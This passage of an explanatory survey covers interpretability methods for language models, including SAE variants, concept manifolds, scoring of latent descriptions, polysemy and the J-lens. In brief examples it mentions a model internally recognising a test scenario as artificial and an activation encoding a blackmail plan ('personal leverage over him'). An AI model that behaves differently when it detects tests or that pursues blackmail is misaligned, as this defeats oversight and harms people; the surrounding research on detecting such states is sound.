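The subspace-aware SAE (SASA) groups directions during training. Each entry in its dictionary is a group of several decoder directions that fire together, and the sparsity limit applies to groups instead of single directions. A penalty shrinks unneeded dimensions within each group. A circle can then occupy one group, and using both of its coordinates counts only once toward the sparsity limit.

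The researchers compared SASA with three types of ordinary SAE on GPT-2 Small. Each had 24,576 decoder directions, which SASA arranged in 4,096 groups of six. The tests used ten concept families, such as weekdays, countries and colours. For member prediction, the researchers chose the SASA group, or up to six ordinary latents, that best detected a family, and trained a classifier to predict from the firing values which member was present. Family absorption measures how much of a concept other latents carry when its main latents fall short.

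| Measure | SASA | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Member prediction | 86.2% | 68.9% (best) |
| Family absorption (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% (best) |
| Preservation of the model's predictions | 98.7% | 99.6–99.7% |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 83.2% | 86.3–88.4% |

SASA keeps more of each family in one group, but it reconstructs activations slightly less well and its groups are harder to describe. A group's description has to cover all its members, which probably makes it less precise.

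Interventions on a SASA for Mistral-7B show that the groups affect the model's output. In sentences that called for a month name, removing the month group's subspace from the activation lowered the probability of one from 86.1% to 40.9%. For weekdays, the probability fell from 90.0% to 45.2%. Removing other groups or random subspaces changed these probabilities by less than two percentage points. This shows that the month subspace influences whether the model names a month, but it doesn't show that each position in the subspace represents a particular month. A separate intervention moved activations around the rings and changed the probabilities of individual day and month names.

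A SASA group does not always match a single concept. One group in GPT-2 fires on days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. In Mistral-7B, eight groups respond to month names, compared with 77 latents in an ordinary SAE, although two of the eight account for 67% of the activity. Researchers would still have to run something like the separability and mixture tests within each group.

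### Clustering activations instead of latents

In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a region of any shape where activations are dense, and they find these regions without using latents. For each layer of nine models, they took activations for 100,000 tokens, reduced them to 50 dimensions with UMAP and clustered them with HDBSCAN.

They checked the clusters in three ways. The median share of tokens in a cluster was 45%, and the share fell from about 65% in early layers to 40% in later ones. The median score for how well separated the clusters are was 0.27, on a scale from −1 to 1. They also measured how much UMAP distorted the distances between activations. This error fell from 10–12 in early layers to 3–4 in later ones, but the absolute values are hard to interpret because UMAP does not preserve the original scale.

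These checks don't test whether a cluster is curved or can be broken up. A dense region could be a ring, a shapeless blob or several overlapping concepts. The method could also divide the days of the week into seven concepts, because it separates concepts at gaps in density, and in Engels and colleagues' plots the days are at separate points with little between them. The method drops the assumption that concepts are straight lines, but it doesn't show that the regions it finds are manifolds.

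### Many lines or one curve

Even if the circles exist, one-dimensional features can still describe them. Seven latents, one for each day, can reproduce the seven points exactly. More generally, as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* acknowledges, an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry. An ordinary SAE's latents also contain most of the information if enough of them are used. In SASA's member-prediction test, raising the limit from six directions to 24 improved the best ordinary SAE's score from 68.9% to 86.7%, while SASA's score rose to 94.8%.

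A circle can arise from features that are separate by design. In the word experiment by Prieto and colleagues, the months formed a circle although each was a separate input. It would be accurate to say that the network represents the months with twelve one-dimensional features whose directions overlap.

This description is not unique, because ten latents can cover a circle equally well after any rotation. The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues does not apply, because it requires features to occur in every combination, and days mostly exclude each other. When the Llama study compared SAEs of different types, the individual latents matched poorly, but the coordinates that each SAE gave to points on a particular manifold agreed closely. The manifold is therefore more reproducible than the latents, although this doesn't show which the model uses.

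Text that leaves the choice between two days open could help decide whether the days are separate features or one multi-dimensional concept. If they were separate features, the model could represent Monday and Wednesday as both possible without also representing Tuesday. A single plane doesn't allow this, because the average of Monday and Wednesday is the same vector as Tuesday at 0.62 strength. If activations for text that could mean either Monday or Wednesday contain components outside the plane that distinguish this case from Tuesday, and the model's answers depend on those components, the plane is not the whole representation.

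How the model computes with days also helps show whether they form one concept. A model that adds two days by rotating the angle can use the same rule from every starting point, including points between days, whereas a model that looks up answers from separate day features needs an entry for each combination of day and duration. The interventions by Engels and colleagues show that two coordinates carry most of the relevant information in early layers, which favours the circle, but they don't establish that later layers perform a rotation. Intermediate points such as "very late on Monday" are weaker evidence, because blending a Monday latent with a Tuesday latent would produce the same points.

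Engels and colleagues still treat an activation as a sum of features, each in its own low-dimensional linear subspace. They reject only the assumption that every such subspace is a line.

### One object, two dimensions or seven names

Even after researchers agree that a group is one manifold, they can count it as one concept, count its dimensions, or count the named points on it. Its dimension can mean either the number of values needed to locate a point on the manifold or the number of dimensions of the flat space that contains it.

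| Concept | Shape | Manifolds | Values needed to locate a point | Dimensions of the containing space | Named points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | Circle | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Months | Circle | 1 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Years (in Llama) | Helix | 1 | 1 | 3 | One per year |
| Colours (in Llama) | Paraboloid | 1 | 2 | 3 | No fixed number |

The shared intensity in Engels and colleagues' clusters would add another dimension. None of these numbers equals the number of latents. In Mistral-7B, for example, 77 latents respond to months, and a larger dictionary may add more latents to the same circle.

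Counting manifolds is appropriate for listing the variables that a model represents. The dimension of the space containing each manifold matters more for how much room the variables take up, but it is hard to measure. In a test on artificial data, SASA groups that matched one-dimensional features had an average effective dimension of 4.2, even with the penalty on unneeded dimensions.

Counting named points comes closest to the everyday meaning of "concept", but it works only when there is a fixed list of names, as there is for days and months. For temperature, the Llama researchers used 150 values in degrees Fahrenheit to map the curve, and seven words from "freezing" to "burning" to test its effect on the model's output. The same curve could therefore be counted as 150 named points or as seven.

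## Testing whether one direction expresses one idea

The grouping methods above treat each latent as a single item, but one latent can respond to several unrelated ideas. Counting such a latent once undercounts the concepts. Researchers check for this by examining the texts on which a latent fires and asking what those texts have in common. This is difficult mainly because people and language models can find a common theme in almost any set of similar texts.

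### Describing a latent and scoring the description

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Researchers run a large collection of text through the model and keep the passages on which the latent fires most strongly.
2. A language model, the explainer, reads these passages with the firing tokens marked and writes a short description.
3. Another language model, the scorer, reads the description and predicts whether the latent fires on new passages, or how strongly.

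*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes several ways of scoring. In simulation, the scorer predicts the latent's firing value at each token, and the score is usually the correlation between the predicted and real values. In detection, it predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it is given a passage with some tokens marked and predicts whether the latent fires on those tokens.

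A common score for detection and fuzzing is balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's success rates on firing and non-firing passages. If the scorer is right about 18 of 20 firing passages and 4 of 5 non-firing ones, the score is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, compared with an expected 0.5 for random guessing.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) prompts its explainer to write one or two sentences and to "focus on the common pattern across all examples". An explainer that follows this prompt will look for one theme even when the examples contain two.

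### How a good score can hide a second idea

Zhang and Wang give the example of a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. Suppose it fires at about 10 on Socrates and at 4 on Los Angeles. The passages where it fires most strongly are all about Socrates, so a description based on them covers only Socrates. Scoring the description may not expose the mistake. If the latent fires on 0.01% of tokens, a random sample of 1,000 tokens has about a one in ten chance of including any on which it fires, and a scorer that always predicts "does not fire" would look nearly perfect.

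Zhang and Wang address this by dividing a latent's inputs into low, medium and high firing. The scorer sees one passage from each third and uses the description to order them by how strongly the latent fires. A random guess is right one time in six. A description that mentions only Socrates doesn't help the scorer order two passages that are both about something else. In a test with 80 artificial latents, the researchers compared each correct description with one that swapped the medium and high triggers. The correct description scored higher on the ranking test for all 80 latents, compared with 67 for simulation with firing values sorted into bins and at most 22 for yes-or-no scoring. On real SAEs, the scorer got the full order right a little over 60% of the time, and slightly less often for the latents that contribute most to activations.

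The choice of texts also affects what a direction appears to express. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues asked annotators to look for patterns in the sentences that scored highest along directions in BERT, an older language model. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sentence sets from BERT's own coordinates, 82% of those from random directions, and 14% of random sets of sentences. Sentences that lie close together in activation space tend to be similar, so the top sentences for any direction will often have something in common. One coordinate also had three confident but incompatible descriptions, each from a different collection of text.

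A vague description can hide a mixture even if the passages cover every trigger. "Proper names" fits both Socrates and Los Angeles, and it will score well unless the non-firing passages contain many other names. Vague descriptions are common. In the data that *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) analyses, the ten most frequent descriptions covered 38.9% of the latents that had one, and about 100 latents shared the description "plural nouns". If "plural nouns" scored 0.95 for one of these latents, it would predict well when that latent fires, but it might predict the others equally well.

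Some scores also reflect how researchers built the test. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for latents of GPT-2 Small on Neuronpedia, the public catalogue. Non-firing passages had 3.6 marked tokens on average, and firing passages had 1.9. A rule that only counted the marks, and was given the number in each non-firing passage, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

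Chen found no sign that the language models were counting marks, and the result doesn't show that published rankings of latents or dictionaries are wrong. But a score of 0.84 is weak evidence for a description if a rule that ignores the description can score higher. Chen also ran simulation on passages cut at random points, which removes clues about where the latent fires. The correlation was 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the descriptions do carry information.

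### PRISM: one description per cluster of texts

PRISM, a method by Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, allows for several ideas from the start. It works on both neurons and latents:

1. Take 512-token excerpts and compute the average firing in each. Choose 1,000 excerpts at evenly spaced points within the top 1%, instead of only the very strongest.
2. Convert each excerpt to a vector with a text-embedding model, and sort the vectors into five clusters with k-means.
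3. Give a language model the 20 strongest excerpts from each cluster, with the most active tokens marked, and have it describe what they share.

Kopf and colleagues then compute two scores. The first is the average cosine similarity between the five descriptions, where a low value suggests several concepts. The second, called AUC, measures whether the descriptions are accurate. For each description, a language model writes ten new texts about the concept, and the researchers compare firing on these with firing on 1,000 ordinary texts. AUC is the probability that a text about the concept produces more firing than an ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance.

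They tested about 60 neurons or latents in each of four models. The last column gives the AUC for single descriptions from earlier methods.

| Tested units | Best of five descriptions | Average of five | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

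Picking the best of five descriptions inflates the score. When Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions written for other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. The real descriptions scored 0.85, which is clearly better, but 0.65 is a fairer baseline than 0.5.

Concluding that a neuron has several concepts should require several accurate descriptions of it, and the averages give little support for this outside GPT-2 XL. In Llama, a neuron's five descriptions often differed from each other about as much as randomly chosen descriptions do. Llama's neurons may respond to many ideas, but with an average AUC of 0.52, most of the descriptions may simply be wrong. The Gemma latents had the most similar descriptions, which suggests one concept each, but those descriptions did not predict firing either, perhaps partly because averaging over 512 tokens hides a latent that fires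 on only a few of them.

The number of clusters also affects the result. K-means returns five clusters whether the latent responds to one idea or twenty. Kopf and colleagues expect a latent with one idea to get five similar descriptions, and therefore a high similarity score. But the score doesn't reliably distinguish a mixture of unrelated ideas from one broad idea. Suppose two descriptions of the same idea have a cosine of 0.9, two unrelated ones 0.2, and two varieties of one broad idea 0.55. If four descriptions cover one idea and the fifth covers an unrelated one, the average pairwise cosine is 0.62, which is higher than the 0.55 for five varieties of one broad idea.

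| What the five clusters contain | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| One narrow idea | 0.90 |
| Two unrelated ideas, in four clusters and one | 0.62 |
| Five varieties of one broad idea | 0.55 |
| Two unrelated ideas, in three clusters and two | 0.48 |
| Five unrelated ideas | 0.20 |

The broad idea falls between the two mixtures of unrelated ideas, so no cut-off classifies all three correctly. The clusters also depend on what whole excerpts are about, not just on the tokens that trigger the latent. A "Tuesday" latent could get separate clusters for court documents, emails and news. If the descriptions mention these settings, the latent will look more mixed than it is. Kopf and colleagues found that the language model tended to add context that a human annotator left out.

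### NeuronScope: splitting the description

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits a neuron's description instead of the texts. A language model first writes a long explanation of the neuron, including every plausible pattern. The method then breaks this explanation into conditions that can be tested separately, and a clustering algorithm merges those that mean nearly the same thing. Finally, the method rewrites each cluster's description over about five rounds, using the description's score on held-out text as feedback.

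The number of ideas is no longer fixed in advance. Liu and colleagues found that the average number per neuron varied by layer, from 4.5 to 5.5 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and actual firing by 0.05 to 0.10. It didn't affect the number of ideas, because the clustering happens before the rewriting.

Llama's neurons may be more mixed, but the first explanations for Llama may also have listed more patterns. Because the explainer keeps any plausible pattern, a spurious one can remain as a separate idea despite a poor score. NeuronScope also can't recover an idea that the first explanation missed, whereas PRISM can find a cluster of texts that an explainer reading everything at once would have missed. With either method, a count would be more convincing if it included only ideas whose descriptions each predict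 firing on their own.

### Words with two senses

A latent can look as if it mixes concepts when it responds to a word with more than one meaning. A model receives the same token for "bank" whether the text is about money or rivers, and has to infer the meaning from context. A latent that responds to the word itself will fire in both cases. Someone reading its top passages might conclude that it stores two unrelated concepts, finance and rivers, although it responds only to the word. Someone who looks only at the marked tokens could make the opposite mistake and assume that "bank" is a single concept.

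Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much the word itself affects neuron activations. They took 407 nouns and verbs, each with at least two distinct senses, from text in which people had labelled the sense of each word. They then compared activations for pairs that shared both word and sense, only the word, only the sense, or neither.

In all nine models, sharing a word made activations more similar than sharing a meaning did. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine was 0.117 for the same word in different senses and 0.076 for synonyms. That gap is 45% of the range between pairs that share both word and sense and pairs that share neither. In GPT-2, the equivalent figure fell from 74% to 29% over the layers. This fits *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025), which found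 that deeper layers help to distinguish senses. Some of the overlap is unavoidable in a model that processes text from left to right, because the words that determine the meaning of "bank" may come after it.

Ait Hou and Hwa counted an SAE latent as blending two senses if its average firing on them differed by less than half a standard deviation. In GPT-2, 18% to 32% of active latents met this criterion, depending on the layer, and the figures were nearly the same for dictionaries of 32,000 and 128,000 latents. In Pythia-410M, with a dictionary of 65,000 latents, the range was 19% to 36%.

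A larger dictionary therefore doesn't remove the overlap, at least in this range of sizes. By contrast, the mixed "transformer" latent from Peng and colleagues did separate in a larger dictionary. The overlap may persist because GPT-2 represents word forms as features of their own, in which case an accurate dictionary of any size would need latents for them.

But latents that have nothing to do with a particular word also meet the criterion. Ait Hou and Hwa's main example fires about equally on both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and on 47.5% of all inputs. Neuronpedia clearly mislabels it as "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes word form, but these words have no spelling in common, so the latent more likely responds to something very general. A latent for nouns would also fire equally on both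 senses of "bank". So the 18% to 32% doesn't measure how many latents mix two concepts, or even how many respond to a spelling.

Synonyms help to distinguish these cases:

| What the latent responds to | "bank" (money) | "lender" | "bank" (river) | "riverside" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "bank" | Fires | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| Lending | Fires | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| Lending and riversides | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires |

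A latent for all nouns would also fire in all four cases, so one would need unrelated nouns to rule that out.

### Latents and concepts as overlapping sets

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies, and compare it with the set of inputs on which a latent fires. The two kinds of set can overlap without matching, as in this small invented example:

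| Input | Latent 1 | Latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | Fires | Fires |
| Lion | Fires | Silent |
| Car | Silent | Fires |

Latent 2 looks like a mixture of tigers and cars. The two latents fire together only on tigers, so as a pair they identify tigers exactly. Only latent 2 fires on cars, and it also fires on tigers, so this dictionary has no latent, or set of latents firing together, that picks out only cars.

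Zhang and colleagues express this with two functions. For a set of inputs A, f(A) is the set of latents that fire on every input in A. For a set of latents M, g(M) is the set of inputs on which all of them fire. The dictionary can pick out A if and only if g(f(A)) = A and at least one latent fires on all of A. This holds for {tiger}, but g(f({car})) is {tiger, car}, so the dictionary can't pick out cars alone. The sets that satisfy g(f(A)) = A, ordered by inclusion, form a concept lattice. In the example, {tiger} has two parents, {tiger, lion} and {tiger, car}, which a tree wouldn't allow. Both parents lie below the set of all three inputs.

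A concept may need several latents because of its position in activation space. In a standard SAE, a latent fires on one side of a flat boundary in that space. If other concepts surround a concept on all sides, no single boundary can separate it from them, but several can enclose it. In an artificial two-dimensional example, one latent matched a surrounded concept with an F1 (a score that penalizes both missed inputs and false alarms, with a maximum of 1) of 0.405, and seven latents together reached 0.887. Each of those latents might seem to mix concepts when examined alone and still provide a useful boundary.

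The researchers also applied the method to 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, using the first letters of about 169,000 tokens as concepts. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with it. That latent matched the letter closely in only 5% of cases. The one for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". It may represent a coherent concept that nobody has a word for, such as "b near the start", though a person testing for "starts with b" would call it impure.

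Some overlaps between two latents had a recognizable meaning. A latent for forms of "add" and one for sorting verbs both fired on words for adding, inserting and deleting. A simple rule described 31% of the overlaps well. Others had no apparent meaning, including some where the latents fired together 18 times as often as expected by chance.

### Spotting the text that does not belong

An intruder test does not use a description. Researchers have long used such tests on word vectors. In *SPINE* (2017), people saw four words that scored high on one dimension and one unrelated word, and had to pick out the unrelated one.

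Paulo and Belrose adapted this test for latents. Each trial has four passages on which a latent fires, all from the same tenth of its range of firing strength, and an intruder on which it doesn't fire. Guessing would find the intruder 20% of the time. The two researchers did the test themselves on 56 latents of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, and found the intruder in 65% of trials. They averaged 78% when the four passages came from the strongest tenth. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on about one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5 got similar results, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ones.

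In a variant of the test, the latent fires on all five passages, but its strength on one falls in a different range. With four passages from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one in 51% of trials. So the text on which a latent fires weakly often differs noticeably from the text on which it fires strongly. The difference could be a second meaning, as with Los Angeles, or a matter of degree, as between mild and strong praise.

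A high score doesn't rule out that a latent expresses two ideas. Suppose half of a latent's firing passages are about Socrates and half about Los Angeles, and the judge recognizes both themes. In one trial in eight, all four of the latent's passages share a theme, and in three in eight they split evenly. In both cases, the intruder is the only passage that doesn't share a theme with another. In the remaining half of trials, the split is three to one, and the judge has to guess between the intruder and the one passage on the other theme. The expected accuracy is 1/8 + 3/8 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 75%. If only a tenth of the passages are about Los Angeles, the expected accuracy rises to 85%. The test is good at detecting latents with no pattern, but a latent with two clear triggers can score higher than one with a single subtle trigger.

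Surface form can also make the test too easy. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model of proteins, notes that latents for particular amino acids are interpretable by construction. A latent for the word "bank" would likewise pass, because the same word is marked in all four firing passages.

### A broad idea or a loose collection

Suppose one latent fires on trains, ferries and buses, and another on Socrates and Los Angeles. Both would produce several clusters of text. For the first, the description "public transport" also predicts cases that were not in the sample, such as trams, and rules out near misses such as racing cars. For the second, "Socrates or Los Angeles" fits perfectly but predicts nothing new, while "proper names" wrongly predicts firing on Plato and San Francisco. Researchers can test for this difference by writing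 a description from some of the clusters and checking it on the others and on near misses.

The near misses matter a lot. In the study of first letters, a rule for the "b" latent scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The held-out tokens evidently included too few cases where the rule fails.

If no description passes, the explainer may have missed the pattern. For example, an explainer that searches only for topics could miss that a latent firing on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" responds to misspellings. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for distinguishing a missed pattern from the absence of one. It shows a researcher descriptions from three explainers, each with three scores, next to the texts themselves. The researcher can then record that the descriptions missed a pattern in spelling or grammar, that they missed one in the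 context, or that the latent has no coherent pattern. The scheme has no category for a latent with two clear but unrelated triggers, so a researcher would have to record such latents separately.

Zhang and Wang note that the number of ideas a latent expresses, even a coherent one, depends on the list of concepts it is tested against. The transport latent expresses one idea if the list contains "public transport", but three if the list contains trains, ferries and buses instead.

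## Reading lists of correlated tokens and counting the ideas behind them

The texts on which a latent fires are evidence about its meaning, and so is the list of tokens that its direction makes the model more likely to produce. Researchers can also compute such a list for a neuron or a whole activation, and the words are often easy to recognize. But the number of words in an activation's list is a poor measure of how many concepts are active, because a single idea can take up dozens of places in the list and another may appear only as a fragment of a word.

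### From an activation to a ranked list

A language model's last step multiplies the final-layer activation by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token. A token's score is the dot product of its row with the activation. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer and sorts the tokens by score. This works well in late layers because each layer adds to the activation instead of replacing it. In earlier layers, the model may represent a concept along a different direction from the one in the unembedding, which makes the list unreadable.

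Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A small change to the activation at one layer and position shifts the final-layer activations at that position and all later ones. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes this shift. The J-lens averages the matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

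J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final-layer activation at the same or a later position. The list then comes from the model's usual last steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U × norm(J_ℓh))

The norm step rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves the activation unchanged. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector of one token, so the same calculation works for an SAE latent's decoder direction.

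In an invented two-dimensional example, the unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "Mars" and (0, 1) for "red", and an early activation h is (0, 2). The logit lens ranks "red" first. If the later layers swap the two coordinates on average, J_ℓh is (2, 0) and the J-lens ranks "Mars" first.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, showed a similar pattern on a prompt that required it to identify Mars before answering "red". The top J-lens token was "color" at first, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also returned "Mars" and "red" in later layers, but before that it returned fragments such as "vah". J-lens lists were mostly noise in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they just predicted the next token. They were useful from about 38% to 92% of the network's depth.

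Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer an explanation for the noise in early layers. They show that if activations followed a normal distribution, J_ℓ would be the best linear predictor of the average final-layer activation from the current position on. But real activations are not normally distributed, and the later layers are not linear. In Qwen3-8B, both sources of error grew with distance from the final layer.

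They also found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or a neighbour, so they mostly reflect words the model is about to produce. Others involve a few positions that influence, or depend on, many other positions. A J-lens list can therefore mix upcoming words with concepts that matter over a longer stretch of text.

### Why a top-25 list repeats itself

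Tokens with related meanings tend to have similar J-lens vectors, so when one scores highly, the others do too. For an SAE latent about numerical limits, the top tokens included "limits", "Limit", "lím" and "limit". In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues collected 28 tokens that indicated the model had recognized a test scenario as artificial, including "fake", "fak", "faker", "simulation", "simul" and "simulator". A person would probably count one idea among these tokens, or a few at most.

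Sparse decomposition removes some of this repetition. Suppose an activation from the sentence about a court date is (3, 0, 1), and three tokens have these J-lens vectors:

| Token | J-lens vector | Score | Score after subtracting 3 × "Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tuesday" | (1, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 0 |
| "Tue" | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 2.4 | 0 |
| "court" | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The top two tokens by score are "Tuesday" and "Tue", which leaves out the court. Sparse decomposition instead looks for k vectors whose weighted sum comes close to the activation:

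minimize |h − (a₁v₁ + … + aₖvₖ)|², with every a ≥ 0

The method picks "Tuesday" first, subtracts its contribution, and scores the other vectors against what is left. "Tue" now scores 0, so the second pick is "court". With more vectors, the method also readjusts the earlier weights after each pick.

The result is less redundant, but it can still repeat an idea. If the activation had been (3, 0.5, 1), the third pick would have been "Tue", and the three vectors would have represented only two ideas.

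Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the set of points such sums can reach, usually with k at most 25. The limit on k serves the same purpose as the sparsity limit in an SAE, because there are more J-lens vectors than dimensions.

### About 25 vectors at one moment

Gurnee and colleagues estimated how many J-lens vectors are active at one moment by increasing k, the number of vectors used in the reconstruction, and comparing each improvement with the improvement from random directions. They defined occupancy as the value of k at which another J-lens vector improves the reconstruction less than another random direction. Occupancy was close to zero in the first third of the network, then levelled off at a median of about 25, though it varied with the context.

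These vectors make up only a small part of the activation. With k set to the median occupancy, they explained at most 10% more of the variance than random directions did. Even a concept's own vector lies mostly outside J-space.

The figure of 25 depends on which random directions are used as the control. As with cosine similarities, evenly spread random directions are a lenient baseline, and a stricter one would probably lower the figure.

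Gurnee and colleagues point out that several vectors may together represent one broader concept, so 25 is not a count of concepts. They ran a separate experiment to measure capacity in concepts.

### What a list contains after "shark"

The prompts in this experiment were comma-separated lists of words. After only "shark", the J-lens list already contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, animal words dominated the list, including many that had not appeared in the prompt.

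Gurnee and colleagues then used lists of 80 words, either unrelated or all from one category. At each comma, they counted a word as present if it was among the top 25 J-lens tokens in at least one layer of the useful range.

| Prompt | Words present at a comma |
|---|---|
| Unrelated words, all useful layers together | About 6 of those seen so far |
| Unrelated words, one layer | 1 or 2 of those seen so far |
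| One category, all useful layers together | Nearly all 80 after the first few items, including words not yet seen |

When the words were unrelated, the number stayed flat as the prompt got longer because older words dropped out. The gap between six words and one or two exists because different layers hold different words.

With a single category, the model can't have been recalling 80 separate words, since it had not yet seen most of them. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that it was representing one idea, the category, which the J-lens shows as the many tokens that belong to it.

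The total of nearly 80 is possible only because the measure combines the top-25 lists of about 14 layers, and each layer can contribute at most 25 words. When the researchers repeated the count in a single layer, the numbers were lower but the pattern was similar.

The unseen words could also be candidates for the next word. The J-lens measures which tokens an activation makes more likely, now or later, and in a list of animals the next word is likely to be an animal. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that next-word predictions sometimes appear in the middle layers. "Swimming" fits this explanation less well than "whale" does, although after one word there is little evidence that the list will contain only animals. On either explanation, counting each token as a separate remembered item would be a mistake.

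In another test, each prompt had four blocks of 20 words, each from a different category. A category's words appeared in the token lists at the start of its block, stayed throughout, and disappeared within a few words of the next category. In a prompt with eight animals followed by eight colours, colour words dominated after the first colour. The words of a category appear and disappear together, which is a better reason to count them as one idea than similar meaning alone. But next-word predictions would also change at these points, so this test doesn't rule out that the lists reflect those predictions.

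In these results, the number of ideas per token depends on how closely the tokens are related. Each token present in a list of unrelated words corresponds to roughly one idea, while 80 tokens from one category may correspond to a single idea. An occupancy of 25 could therefore mean many ideas or very few.

How easily ideas share a token also depends on what the model is doing with them. In another experiment, the model was told to concentrate on two things while copying an unrelated sentence. With citrus fruits and farm animals, one topic was in the top ten on 46% of the tokens where the other was. The rate was 53% in a control that compared separate prompts, so the topics hardly interfered with each other. With citrus fruits and the calculation 3² − 2, the rate was 9%, compared with 29% in the control. The answer to the calculation still came near the top of the list at some point in 72%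 of trials, down from 95% when the calculation was the only extra task. A fixed number of slots would not explain why two topics can share a token much more easily than a topic and a calculation can.

### One idea spread over several tokens

The opposite problem arises because the J-lens has vectors only for single tokens. The concept "prompt injection" (instructions hidden in a text and meant to hijack a model) shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and a reader has to recognize that they belong together. "Photosynthesis" shows up only as "phot". A token count would include the first concept twice and could easily miss the second.

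Gurnee and colleagues tried to handle words of several tokens with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word but stop just before it. They then compared the average activation at the end of these passages with the average for other words to get a direction for the whole word. On one prompt, the template lens found "blackmail" where the J-lens found "black". Its success rate was about the same for concepts of one to four tokens, whereas the J-lens's rate fell sharply with length. But the researcher has to choose the words in advance, and each word requires a few hundred passages.

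*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces Concept Lens, which doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. One example is a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model needs the intermediate concept "black hole" to produce the answer, "event horizon". In layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth.

Concept Lens first proposes candidates by taking tokens from the J-lens list and having the model complete each one in light of the prompt, so "black" can become "black hole". To score each candidate, it runs the model on a fixed text that contains the candidate, followed by an unrelated fact about Paris. It subtracts the usual average from the activations on that fact to get a direction for the candidate, then compares this direction with the original activation. Adding the vectors for "black" and "hole"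 would be simpler, but it would give the same result for "hole black".

Gong, Huang and Wang tested the directions on 500 words that are normally single tokens, splitting each into two fragments, such as "air" and "port". For 98.0% to 99.8% of the words, depending on the model, the closest J-lens vector was that of the original word. Using only the first fragment or averaging the two fragments identified the original word at most 66.8% of the time.

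The full method is much less reliable. Across five models and 2,400 prompts, it placed the intended concept in the top ten for 36.6% of prompts when it started from the J-lens and 54.5% when it started from the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens designed to be more accurate in early layers. The template lens reached 21.7%. The main difficulty is proposing the right candidate. When the researchers added the correct concept to the candidates, it reached the top ten for 80.2% to 98.8% of prompts.

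Concept Lens shows ideas that span several tokens, but counting the entries in its lists can still overstate the number of ideas. It ranks phrases and single tokens together, so "black hole" and "black" may both appear. Longer phrases can also repeat an idea. Gurnee and colleagues also trained models to describe an activation in ten short phrases. For the activation behind "blackmail", the phrases included "blackmail him by revealing", "expose his affair and" and "personal leverage over him", which all describe one plan.

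### Counting clusters among the top concepts

A simple way to correct for repetition is to sort the vocabulary into clusters of related words and count the clusters in a list instead of the words. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that represents images and text in the same space. Its method, GRACE, describes an image as a weighted combination of concepts from a fixed vocabulary, so its lists resemble those of a lens. The vocabulary has 15,000 concepts taken from image captions.

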